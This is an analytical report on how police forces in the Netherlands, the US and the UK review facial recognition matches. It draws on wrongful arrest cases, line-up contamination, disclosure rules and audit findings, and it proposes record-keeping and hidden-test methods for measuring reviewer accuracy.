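In the Dutch procedure, the people who compare faces work separately from the investigation team and should not know the background to the case. An examiner checks the probe image, runs the search and looks through the candidates. If the examiner finds a possible match, two more experts each make a full comparison without consulting each other. If the experts cannot agree, the most cautious conclusion prevails. The investigators then look for corroboration or discard the lead, but they cannot upgrade a doubtful match.

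The framework is not quite consistent about how to handle disagreements. According to its text, investigators receive the most cautious conclusion, so if one expert sees many similarities and another sees only some, the investigators would be told that there are some. In its diagram, however, a match goes forward only if all three people reach the same conclusion. Either way, one expert who sees no match can stop it from going forward.

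The Dutch police also check for missed offenders. If the first examiner finds nobody, another expert repeats the whole search, and any possible match from this second search also needs review by two others.

How many true matches are lost to so many checks depends on the reviewers' ability. If reviewers performed as the volunteers did and their errors coincided only by chance, three acceptances would have a likelihood ratio of about 32, but only 30% of true matches would be accepted all three times. If the repeat search returned the same candidates, it would raise this share to 40% and reduce the ratio to about 24. Trained examiners should reject far fewer true matches, but the framework gives no error rates for the Dutch team.

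The review is also less blind than the framework suggests, because the two experts receive only pairs of images that a colleague has already called a possible match. The police could fix this by mixing in pairs that this first examiner rejected.

INTERPOL uses two examiners and passes on a match only if both agree. Its examiners are separate from the investigators and do not know the case. The framework recommends that every police force have a second expert check a result before investigators receive it. This check does not have to be blind, and the recommendation is not binding.

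The New York Police Department's specialist unit, the Facial Identification Section, made about 26,000 analyses in 2025. Department policy requires a peer review and a supervisor's approval before a candidate goes to investigators, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. A supervisor can therefore stop a match that two colleagues have accepted, although a peer review is not necessarily blind.

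The department also doesn't always follow its own procedure. The city's police watchdog found that about a third of the searches recorded in 2024 and 2025 by another part of the department, the Intelligence Division, were marked as having no supervisory review, although the watchdog considered the written rules ambiguous. Units also failed to document peer reviews, which made it hard to tell whether anyone had done them.

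Investigators can also bypass a specialist unit. In one case, a New York investigator got a fire department official to search for a pro-Palestinian demonstrator in Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition service. A judge found that this clearly broke police policy. A separate unit protects people only if its refusal is final and investigators cannot get a match elsewhere.

The watchdog also warned that separate record systems in New York created a risk of duplicate searches with conflicting results. Two teams that reach different answers without knowing about each other have accidentally done something like a blind review, but if nobody compares their answers, the investigator may act on whichever one arrives. The department says it has since centralised the Intelligence Division's searches and requests.

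In Britain, an operator verifies a match from the candidate list and, as POST describes, passes it to the investigating officer, who has the case file. The operator may well have no role in the case, but the investigator's check fails all four tests of independence. The investigator has a role and a stake in the case, knows the operator's verdict, and is therefore likely to repeat the operator's mistakes.

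The investigator's check still has some value, because the investigator can reject a match that the operator accepted. But the investigator may wrongly count agreement with the operator as a second piece of evidence. Training is unlikely to prevent this, since Biometric Update reports that it exists mostly for operators of the national database. The inspectors also found that less experienced investigators were more likely to request searches, so the least prepared people often do the final check.

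### An outside panel

Bocconetti and Gonnella's proposal for Antigone goes furthest in taking the review away from the police. It would give the review to a panel of professors and rights campaigners with no role in the investigation and no career in the police.

A reviewer who is independent of the investigation might still have a stake in the result. Antigone would prefer to abolish facial recognition, and a reviewer who shares that view might find reasons to reject good matches, just as a detective might find reasons to accept bad ones. Both would have trouble meeting the Court of Justice's condition of neutrality.

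The number of searches is an even bigger obstacle, since New York alone runs about 500 analyses a week. Showing the panel only the matches that police reviewers had accepted would reduce its workload, but the panel would then know the reviewers' verdict.

A panel like this would be more useful for supervising the reviewers. It could choose the test they must pass, include known false matches in their work and set the rule for resolving disagreements. The World Economic Forum's framework suggests a similar body, an independent ethics committee that periodically reviews how the police use the technology. Lawyers and campaigners could contribute a good deal to such a committee even if they are not good at comparing unfamiliar faces.

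Bocconetti and Gonnella do not specify what the panel would see or whether the police could overrule it. If the police could act on a match that the panel had rejected, the panel's independence would not protect anyone. But if the panel's rejection were final, investigators would need another way to pursue a suspect against whom they had other strong evidence. The simplest solution is to make the rejection final for the facial match only. Investigators could still make an arrest, but they would have to justify it without the match.

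## Deciding whether a reviewed match justifies an arrest

An investigator needs corroboration to justify an arrest without the match. The simplest test is to remove the match from the file and see what still connects the person to the offence. This means also removing everything that depends on the likeness, including the reviewer's verdict, the investigator's own comparison and any witness's choice of the candidate's photograph.

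The strength of evidence depends on what it shows, not how the police found it. If a match leads officers to a man who has the stolen laptop, the laptop is evidence against him, even though they would never have found it without the search, because an innocent lookalike would be very unlikely to have it. A likelihood ratio for such evidence should therefore compare how probable the evidence is if the man is the offender with how probable it is if he is an innocent lookalike.

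Evidence can also count against the candidate, as distance did in Alvi Choudhury's case. A search of a national gallery can return a lookalike from anywhere in the country, but the offender must have been at the scene.

### Why a line-up repeats the match

American police often follow up a match by showing a witness six photographs, one of the candidate and five of "fillers", people known to be innocent. This can be a fair check on a suspect found without facial recognition. If police suspect the wrong man because of his car, for example, there is no reason to expect him to look more like the offender than the fillers do.

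Facial recognition software selects a candidate for resembling the offender, and officers then select the line-up fillers for resembling the candidate. In its complaint on behalf of Robert Dillon, the ACLU argues that an innocent candidate will therefore almost always be the person in the line-up who looks most like the offender. A witness who picks him makes the same mistake as the software, because both choose him for that resemblance.

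Suppose, hypothetically, a witness picks the suspect 60% of the time if he is the offender. If he is innocent, the witness picks him 6% of the time when the police suspected him because of his car, and 40% of the time when a facial recognition search found him because he resembles the offender. The witness's choice has a likelihood ratio of 10 in the car case (60 ÷ 6) but only 1.5 after a search (60 ÷ 40).

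If a match has a 10% chance of being right before review, an untrained reviewer's acceptance raises that chance to 26%, based on the strictest setting in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment. If a witness then picks the suspect out of a line-up, an investigator who gives that identification its ordinary weight would put the chance at 78%, when it is really about 35%. Even 35% may be too high, because a lookalike who has fooled a reviewer is more likely than most to fool a witness.

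Detroit's police chief conceded in 2023 that a candidate from a facial recognition search can "taint the photo lineup". In a 2025 ruling in *Woodruff v. Oliver*, a federal court in Michigan observed that a witness is likely to select a false match because the search returns the closest faces. The ACLU (2026) quotes both in a letter to the police chief of Montgomery County, Maryland.

Police could make these line-ups fairer by choosing fillers who resemble the offender, just as known non-matches are chosen for a blind review. However, it will be hard to find fillers who resemble the offender as closely as the suspect does.

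An investigator who compares the candidate with the footage adds even less than a witness, who at least saw the offender in person.

### Kimberlee Williams

Four American cases show what police have treated as corroboration. Prosecutors dropped the charges in all four. Many of the details come from lawyers for the people arrested, so they are allegations rather than findings.

In December 2019, a woman used forged cheques to withdraw about $17,000 from a SunTrust bank in Potomac, Maryland. The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’*, a Washington Post report, describes how a bank investigator posted stills of her on CrimeDex, an online community where police and corporate investigators share bulletins. Somebody replied that facial recognition software suggested that she was Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. It is still unclear who ran the search, which image and gallery they used,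 and how many other candidates the software returned.

The bank investigator compared the stills with Williams's arrest photographs and gave her name to the Montgomery County police. One detective wrote in April 2020 that he did not know how the bank had identified her and would need "a separate verification". The ACLU found no sign that anyone obtained one. Another detective, Michael Adami, compared the photographs himself, noted that Williams had a previous arrest for writing bad cheques, and applied for charges.

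The bank investigator also sent Williams's name to two neighbouring counties that had seen similar frauds, and wrote only that she "was recognized" from the Montgomery case. Police in both counties compared photographs and charged her too. Three forces had now identified her, but all had started from the same anonymous search.

Apart from the match, the police had only her history of cheque fraud. That was some evidence, but if the search used a gallery of arrest photographs, every candidate it could have returned had been arrested before. Nothing connected her to Maryland. Facebook had recorded her location in Oklahoma during the relevant weeks, and her bank and phone records could have confirmed that she was there.

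Guards at an army base found the warrant on 23 June 2021, when Williams was helping her daughter deliver food. A Montgomery County officer later told her, "It's very obvious it's you." She spent about six months in jails in Oklahoma and Maryland. The last charges were dismissed on 17 December, 177 days after her arrest.

### Robert Dillon

A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search that returned Dillon as a candidate, using photos an officer had taken of a screen with a phone. The sergeant emailed the investigator, Scott O'Connell of the Jacksonville Beach police, reporting a "93% match on facial features". The ACLU alleges that the sergeant did not mention the other candidates, the poor quality of the photos or that a result is only a lead. It also alleges that no colleague checked the sergeant's work.

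O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to Dillon, O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon.

O'Connell then had a colleague show a line-up to the manager of the McDonald's where a man had approached the girl. The police never showed the photographs to the girl herself. The manager had been too busy to follow the encounter, but she knew the man as a regular customer and wrote that she was 100% sure he was Dillon. Her certainty might have seemed convincing because people are much better at recognising faces they know, but she had seen the man only "several times", more than two months had passed, and Dillon was a lookalike.

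The manager had also given O'Connell the best reason to doubt the match by describing the suspect as a regular, which Dillon was unlikely to be because he lived 300 miles away. A search of licence plate camera records had found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. That is weak evidence, since the cameras miss some cars and people can drive borrowed ones. But the ACLU alleges that O'Connell left the camera results, the distance and Dillon's denial out of his application for a warrant.

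Dillon's work records eventually cleared him. Police could also have compared his scar with the original footage, or asked the restaurant for records of the online order the suspect had apparently placed. Dillon spent one night in custody in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest according to the dates in the complaint, although the ACLU says 69.

### Jalil Richardson

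The same sheriff's office arrested another man after a similar search. In April 2025, someone sold a man a stolen car in a Jacksonville car park. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as a candidate. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. The investigators called the result an "85% match", which does not mean it had an 85% chance of being right.

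Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* identifies only one other step, a photo line-up that investigators showed to the buyer and the buyer's brother. The second witness adds little here, because the same lookalike can fool both. Apart from the match and the line-up, the published accounts contain nothing that connects Richardson to the car.

Richardson's time cards showed that he was at work in Charlotte when the seller was in Jacksonville. He told Action News Jax that nobody had contacted him or checked whether he was in Florida (*Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*). Police arrested him in March 2026 and held him for 86 days, 33 in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, before prosecutors dropped the charges in May. By then he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

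The sheriff's office replied that it was "incorrect to assume" that facial recognition had been the deciding factor. But the line-up depended on the facial recognition search, so the search does seem to have been the deciding factor.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake card through Clearview AI. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, the software returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee.

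West Fargo passed the lead to Fargo, where detectives wrongly assumed that the search had also used the surveillance photographs. Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, admitted the mistake in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed on Bogus AI* (2026). Her public defender told KFGO that "it kind of ended at that."

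Even a correct match would have connected Lipps only to the card, as with the driving licence in the Nijeer Parks case. Only the detective's comparison placed her in the bank, and it was a weak check because a thief needs a card photograph that can pass for her own, so anyone who resembles the photograph will probably also resemble the thief.

FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that Lipps used bank records to show she had been in Tennessee. Her lawsuit also alleges that she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the footage does not. A West Fargo investigator had considered the same lead but did not seek a warrant.

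Police arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 and released her on 24 December, after 163 days. In March 2026, MPR News reported that she had been detained for "more than five months". *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) gave six months that September. Gulf News reported that part of her time in the Tennessee jail was also for unrelated probation violations, so the match may not account for her whole detention.

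### Whether the fault lies with the officers

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida runs FACES, a facial recognition system that at least 196 agencies could use in 2022. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed in June, named the office as a defendant. *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful* (Hipos and Yu, 2026) quotes the office's reply, which said that results are "never 'matches'", that officers must establish probable cause by independent means, and that liability rests solely with an officer who fails to do so. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the office called this "a people problem" and said it had required Jacksonville Beach to send officers for training.

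The amended complaint of July 2026 no longer lists the office as a defendant or names FACES as the system behind Dillon's match, so the office's role in his case is uncertain. But the office's argument could apply to any supplier, and there is a good deal of truth in it. West Fargo and Fargo had the same lead, and only Fargo acted on it. In all four cases, ordinary police work would have found records that cleared the person.

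The person who runs a facial recognition search can misuse the result, as can the officer who makes the arrest. The sergeant who ran Dillon's search called the result a "93% match". An investigator taught that results are never matches may well forget this when the specialist reports a match.

Besides the search result, O'Connell also had the manager's identification. Jacksonville Beach's written policy required officers to rely on the "agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search. It did not specify what that determination had to include, so an officer could sincerely believe that a line-up was enough.

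Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, seems to have had the same difficulty. Asked about Dillon's case in 2025, he said that he would probably kick out anyone who offered him a facial recognition hit as probable cause, and that there had "better be a lot more". The following year, his office arrested Richardson after a search and a line-up, evidently counting the line-up as enough additional evidence.

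Training by a supplier would not have helped Williams either. Montgomery County's police had no policy on facial recognition at the time, and they got her name through a bank.

Police had received a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests, which shows that a warning is not enough on its own, particularly if nobody explains which evidence is independent. The ACLU goes further and argues from these cases that warnings do not work. The cases cannot establish that, because they leave out the times when an officer heeded a warning and made no wrongful arrest.

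### Why the known cases give no error rate

Sources disagree on the number of known cases. In its July 2026 complaint, the ACLU counted 15 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect results. In June, News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) had attributed a figure of "more than two dozen" since 2019 to Dillon's attorneys, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 in their own complaint. In September, Clare Garvie, now at the Policing Project, gave a figure of at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in*, which relays a Fox News report.

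Calculating an error rate from any of these figures requires knowing how many arrests follow a search. The total number of searches can't be used instead, because many searches never lead to an arrest. FACES alone ran about 8,000 searches a month, according to a 2021 article, so dividing 15 by all American searches would give a tiny percentage.

The count of wrongful arrests is also incomplete. Williams's case became public almost five years after her arrest. All four people lived hundreds of miles from the crime, which made it fairly easy for them to prove their innocence once somebody looked at the records. A lookalike who lives three streets away and spent the evening alone has no such proof, and may plead guilty to get out of jail. Undiscovered wrongful arrests therefore probably involve people who live closer to the crime than those in the known cases.

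Line-ups played a part in more than half of the 15, but for the same reason, we can't assume that they do in most wrongful arrests. The known cases can show how a false match leads to an arrest, but not how often that happens.

### Detroit's rules on arrests and line-ups

Detroit has adopted rules that address the contaminated line-up directly. Its police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false match and a photo line-up, held him for about 30 hours, and settled his lawsuit in 2024. The ACLU's letter to Montgomery County describes two of the resulting rules:

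- Officers may not make an arrest or request a warrant solely on the basis of a facial recognition lead combined with a line-up or other human identification.
- Before officers hold a line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence, independent of the search, indicates that the suspect committed the crime.

Indiana has a similar law, which forbids a line-up after a search unless other evidence supports the belief that the suspect committed the crime.

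The Detroit rules would have barred the line-ups in the Dillon and Richardson cases, at least on the evidence made public. Lipps's arrest would have broken the first rule, since a detective's comparison is a human identification. Kimberlee Williams's case is less clear because the police also cited her record, so an officer could have argued that the arrest did not rest "solely" on the match and the comparison. Her old conviction in Oklahoma would not have satisfied the stricter line-up rule, which requires evidence about the crime under investigation, in her case a withdrawal in Maryland.

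Some crimes leave no evidence except a face, and Detroit's rules may let those offenders go free. That is a real drawback, but police can still use the lead to look for better footage, check records or ask the candidate for an alibi. Dillon offered to cooperate eight months before his arrest. If those inquiries produce nothing, the only evidence against the candidate is that he looks like the offender, which is also true of any other lookalike in the gallery.

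There is little evidence yet on whether the rules work. The ACLU's complaint lists three wrongful arrests in Detroit, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none after the settlement. That is encouraging but could easily be luck. If wrongful arrests had continued at the earlier rate of about three in five years, the chance of none in the following two years would still have been roughly 30%. Cases can also take more than two years to become public.

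### What judges and defendants need to know

Several of the police forces pointed to later checks by other officials. Anne Arundel County's police noted that a court commissioner reviews all charges. Jacksonville Beach's police said the decision on a warrant belonged to the state attorney's office. In Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), Zibolski accepted that his detectives had overlooked steps, but added that the state's attorney's office had reviewed the case.

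Prosecutors and judges depend on what officers tell them. In Williams's case, Adami wrote that the bank investigator had "developed Williams as the suspect" and did not mention facial recognition, although the bank had told the police about it. Nobody reading his application would have known to ask how good the image was or who else the search had returned.

Dillon's case shows that mentioning the search in a warrant application is not enough. The judge who signed the warrant knew about the search, because O'Connell had quoted the 93%. But O'Connell had also written that the manager picked "the same subject" as the software, which made the line-up look like separate confirmation. To assess an application like this, a judge needs to know that the score is not a probability, how poor the image was, how many candidates the search returned and whether the witness saw the candidate's photograph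 only because of the search. The judge also needs any evidence that points away from the suspect, such as a home 300 miles away.

Defendants have a constitutional claim to some of this information. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused if it is material, meaning roughly that it could have changed the result. Goldberg argues in *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?* (2021) that the other candidates and their scores meet this test because they may support a claim of mistaken identity.

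A Florida appeal court disagreed in *Lynch v. State*. In 2015, two undercover detectives in Jacksonville bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man and secretly photographed him with a phone. A search with one of the pictures returned several candidates, none rated above one star for confidence. An analyst sent the detectives only one, Willie Lynch, with his criminal history. The detectives testified that he was the seller, and he received an eight-year sentence.

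Lynch may have been guilty, since both detectives had met the seller face to face. But before they identified him in court, they had seen his photograph and record, with no photographs of other people to compare. The state never let Lynch see the other candidates' photographs. The appeal court rejected his claim partly because he could not show that those candidates looked like him, which he could hardly do without the photographs.

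Prosecutors might answer that a search result is only a tip, and that they do not have to disclose every tip. This is reasonable if the police later find independent evidence, because the case no longer depends on the tip. It is much less reasonable if the other evidence comes from a witness or officer who saw the candidate's face because of the search, because the defence cannot show that the identification was contaminated without knowing where the photograph came from. Disclosing a candidate list would expose innocent people's photographs, but a court could restrict who sees them.

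Many defendants never get as far as Lynch did. Goldberg reports that the public defender in Pinellas County, whose sheriff runs FACES, had never received facial recognition information from prosecutors under the *Brady* rule. The Fargo Police Department's policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, now requires officers to record search requests to approved agencies in the investigative report. Defence lawyers who receive the report can then ask for information about the search.

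Secrecy can also protect the police from a lawsuit. Kimberlee Williams did not find out for years that facial recognition had led the police to her, and the three-year limit for suing them has now passed.

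## Recording and auditing reviews to find out whether they work

Missing records also stop police forces from finding their own mistakes. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, examined retrospective searches in 2026 and found that forces often could not tell how well they were using them.

### What the inspectors found

The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned the inspection in November 2025. Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. HMICFRS published a 58-page report in November 2026.

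Some investigators made too few inquiries of their own before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took "inappropriate investigative action", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). These findings show that the problem exists, but calculating an error rate would require the number of cases examined.

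The forces' own audits should provide better figures. National rules require each force to audit 1% of its retrospective search records. LBC reports how many did, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council:

| Audit result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the national database | 2 |
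| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

The figures add up to 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales, so only 12 forces could show they had met the requirement. Some of the 22 may have done their audits but not reported them.

The audits did catch some mistakes, including blurred probe images and images with several faces. An auditor can see these problems in the file, but it is much harder to tell from the file whether the reviewer chose the right person.

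A 1% sample is also small. British forces make more than 300,000 search requests a year, so full compliance would produce about 3,000 audited files. A force with 25,000 requests would audit 250, and one with fewer than 1,000 would audit ten at most. Many of the audited searches would contain no match to check. Computer Weekly reports that Police Scotland made 4,006 searches of two databases in the year to March 2024 and found a potential match in 2% of them. A random 1% sample would contain about 40 searches and, on average, less than one match. To test reviewers, auditors should sample from the searches that gave reviewers a candidate to judge.

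Scotland's 2% is also hard to reconcile with the 56% of national database searches that returned a possible match before police chiefs raised the threshold. One figure may count candidates the software returned, and the other may count matches a person accepted. The Scottish review concluded that nobody could assess the system's reliability without knowing its false positive and false negative rates.

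Alongside the inspection, the Home Office published the survey of 779 national database users in which about a third were wrong or unsure about a match's status as evidence. Nearly two thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year, according to Biometric Update. Only 13% of eligible users responded. If people interested in the subject were more likely to respond, users as a whole know less than these results suggest. Investigators who receive matches but never use the database may know even less. The survey measured knowledge of the rules, though, and an officer who knows them well may still be poor at comparing faces.

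Big Brother Watch concluded from the inspection that police "aren't even logging" their retrospective searches. This seems too strong, since the inspectors knew how many requests each force had made. The larger gap appears to be in what forces record about how they use the searches and what results they get.

HMICFRS made 16 recommendations. By 30 June 2027, every force should have a policy on retrospective searches, and national bodies should review the training and audit requirements. By the end of 2027, the police chiefs' council should specify what information forces must keep, and officials should make sure this information allows them to assess outcomes. Neither HMICFRS's summary nor Biometric Update's list of the recommendations includes a recommendation to measure how often reviewers are right.

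The government plans to make Idemia's new algorithm available to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. If forces start collecting good data only after they switch, they will not be able to compare how well reviewers did with the old software and the new. That comparison would be useful because a better algorithm may leave reviewers with fewer but harder mistakes to catch.

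### What the Information Commissioner's audits measured

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had separately completed five audits of police facial recognition by August 2026. They covered South Wales and Gwent, Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports that compliance was generally worse for retrospective searches than for live use. The forces fully accepted 93 of the auditors' 107 recommendations and partly accepted the other 14.

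The auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. They gave Greater Manchester Police a "limited" rating for retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who did what. Their advice to all forces included logging every use, setting standards for image quality and checking accuracy regularly.

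A good data protection rating does not show that reviewers are accurate, because a force can handle photographs lawfully and still accept a wrong match. South Wales Police and Gwent Police received a "high" rating for retrospective searches, which the ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025) defines as strong assurance that procedures are "delivering data protection compliance". South Wales Police has also paid damages for wrongful arrest to a man ranked 32nd on a candidate list.

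*A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) gives outsiders a similar tool for evaluating whether police use of facial recognition is ethical and legal. Measuring how often people choose the right face requires a different kind of audit.

In a November 2026 report on the Metropolitan Police, the ICO made 18 recommendations on retrospective searches and marked three urgent, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. Staff said they searched the national database only when the force's own system, Reveal, returned no match, but the force had not documented this process properly. An auditor needs to know about the first search because its failure to find a match may cast doubt on the later one.

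### What a record must contain

A good record lets somebody else repeat the review without relying on the reviewer's memory:

| What the force records | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The original probe image and every edited version | Whether the image was good enough, and whether an edit added features |
| Software version, gallery, threshold, filters and earlier searches | How likely the search was to return a stranger |
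| Every candidate the reviewer saw, including those rejected | Whether a fresh reviewer chooses the same face from the same list |
| The features the reviewer could use, and the reasons for each verdict | Whether the reviewer relied on details that the image does not show |
| Each reviewer's first verdict and confidence, the time, and what they already knew | Whether the second check was independent of the first |
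| The outcome of the case and the evidence for it | Whether the match was right |

Rejected candidates are easy to leave out of the record, because the investigation continues without them. But an auditor needs them to give a new reviewer the whole list and see which face that person chooses.

The reasons a reviewer records have to be specific enough for someone else to check, such as "mole below the left eye in both images" rather than "good likeness". In Alvi Choudhury's case, a record like this would help settle whether the officers overlooked obvious differences or whether his 2021 photograph really looked like the burglar.

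The operator's verdict and the investigator's need separate, timestamped entries rather than a single "match confirmed" entry. An auditor should be able to see if the investigator opened the file after the operator had accepted the match and agreed four seconds later.

The outcome is the hardest part to record correctly. A conviction may depend on the match itself, and charges may be dropped because a witness refused to testify, so neither result proves whether the match was right. The record should therefore show whether independent evidence confirmed the identification, ruled it out or left it unresolved.

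Suppose a police force follows up 100 accepted matches. Independent evidence confirms 40 and rules out five, while 55 remain unresolved. The share of wrong matches could be anything from 5% to 60%, but the force would report 5% if it counted every unresolved match as correct.

Even perfect follow-up would mostly cover the matches that reviewers accepted. If a reviewer rejects the real offender, investigators normally have no reason to look at that person again, and the file will look the same as if the offender had not been in the gallery.

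Keeping all this conflicts with another legal duty, which is not to keep personal data for longer than necessary. The ICO could not confirm that Metropolitan Police investigators were following the rules on deleting probe images. Most rejected candidates are also people whom the police have no reason to suspect. If an audit will examine only one file in a hundred, the force could compromise by keeping a random sample of complete files in a store that investigators cannot search, with a fixed date for deleting them. It would delete the rest on the normal schedule.

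Software can do much of the recording. The inspectors praised West Yorkshire Police's FaceReveal system for managing and analysing searches, so at least one force already has a tool that other forces could build on.

### Overturned verdicts and complaints

A force that lacks outcome data can count how often a second reviewer overturns the first, but it can't tell from a low rate whether the reviews are accurate or the reviewers simply agree with each other.

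Suppose a search system gives reviewers 100 true matches and 100 false ones, and the reviewers do as well as Edakoth and colleagues' untrained volunteers did at the strictest setting. The first reviewer accepts 67 of the true matches and 21 of the false ones, 88 in all. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the overturn rate is zero and all 21 false matches go to an investigator. If the second reviewer works blind and the two reviewers' errors coincide only by chance, the second overturns about 39 of the 88 acceptances, or 44%, and only about four false matches reach an investigator.

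By this measure, the worse system looks perfect. A high overturn rate doesn't prove the second reviewer is good either, since the second reviewer was wrong to overturn 22 of those 39 verdicts. The rate also depends on how many false matches the software produces, so it can fall after an upgrade even if the reviewers have become worse.

Complaints are no better a measure, because a person has to know about a mistake to complain about it. Kimberlee Williams did not know for years that facial recognition had led to her arrest. Someone whom detectives watched for a week and then ruled out may never find out. A burglary victim will not know that a reviewer rejected the real burglar's photograph. If a force starts telling suspects when it has used facial recognition, complaints will probably rise even if errors fall. The ICO says it monitors cases in which incorrect matches have harmed people.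 Those cases can show what went wrong but not how often such errors happen.

Essex Police's live facial recognition system shows how a low error count can mislead. The force's impact assessment reported one false match in 383,000 scans. But Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, in testing, the system correctly identified only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. A human reviewer who rejected almost every candidate would also make very few false matches.

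Arrest totals have the opposite fault, because they include wrongful arrests. Mahmood has said facial recognition took thousands of dangerous criminals off the streets, but the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live use.

### Hidden test cases

To measure reviewers' errors directly, a force has to give them faces whose identities it already knows. If reviewers know they are being tested, they may take more care than usual, so the best tests look like ordinary work. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Houston's forensic laboratory slips mock cases into its examiners' workload.

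For facial review, an operator could film volunteers with the kinds of cameras that usually supply the force's probe images. The operator checks that a volunteer is not in the police gallery, then uses the footage to search the gallery. Every candidate returned is a known non-match whom the software selected for looking like the volunteer. In other tests, the operator adds an older photograph of the volunteer to the candidate list. The tests need these true matches because a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everyone. The system then puts each test in the reviewer's queue with an ordinary case number.

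A force that already adds known non-matches to real candidate lists, as Stewart and Kukucka suggest, can collect some of these data with little extra work by counting how often reviewers accept one as a match.

Test searches have to look real to the reviewers. Footage of volunteers walking past a camera may look nothing like footage of shoplifters, and staff who handle only two searches a day may notice a third. A force could use footage from solved cases instead, but it would need to know the offender's identity from other evidence, such as DNA or an arrest at the scene. If it relies on an earlier facial match, a colleague may have got that match wrong, and reviewers who correctly reject it would be marked wrong.

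Tests also pose a risk to the people in the gallery, because a false match that a reviewer accepts shows the face of a real person whom the police once detained. The system must stop that verdict from reaching an investigator. Using custody photographs for tests would need a clear legal basis, particularly since HMICFRS found photographs in the gallery that police should already have deleted. A gallery of paid volunteers would avoid this problem, but it would probably be too small to contain many close lookalikes.

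A test should have a similar mix of true and false matches to real searches. People are more likely to miss false matches when they are rare, so a test with too many of them may make reviewers look better than they are. After a test, the force can tell reviewers whether each match was true, something they rarely learn in ordinary casework.

Hidden tests are much less suitable for investigators, because an investigator given a convincing false lead might arrest someone. An auditor can instead check past arrest files to see what corroboration the investigator had at the time.

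### How many tests are enough

A reviewer who makes no mistakes on a test may still make mistakes at work. If the reviewer accepts a share *p* of false matches, the chance of accepting none of *n* independent ones is:

(1 − p)^n

The highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that would still produce such a score 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

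This gives about 3% for 100 known non-matches and about 1% for 300. Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer, unless there are few tests.

| Known non-matches tested | Possible error rate after no mistakes | After one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% | up to 39% |
| 50 | up to 5.8% | up to 9.1% |
| 100 | up to 3.0% | up to 4.7% |
| 300 | up to 1.0% | up to 1.6% |
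| 600 | up to 0.5% | up to 0.8% |

Only non-matching pairs count towards these limits. If half the pairs in a 100-pair test are true matches, there are only 50 chances to accept a stranger, and a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. Showing the same ten lookalikes ten times also does not amount to 100 independent tests.

The number of tests a force needs depends on the length of its candidate lists. Suppose the force wants a reviewer who sees ten strangers to have at most a 5% chance of accepting any of them. The error rate for each face must then be at most about 0.5%, and the reviewer would need to complete nearly 600 tests without a mistake to show this. At five hidden non-matches a week, that would take more than two years.

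It takes far fewer tests to find a very poor reviewer. Someone who accepts 21% of false matches, as the untrained volunteers did, has less than a 1% chance of passing 20 tests without a mistake. But a reviewer with a 2% error rate has a one in three chance of making at least one mistake in 20. A short test is therefore useful for deciding whom to test further, but a force should not dismiss anyone after a single error or certify anyone after a perfect score.

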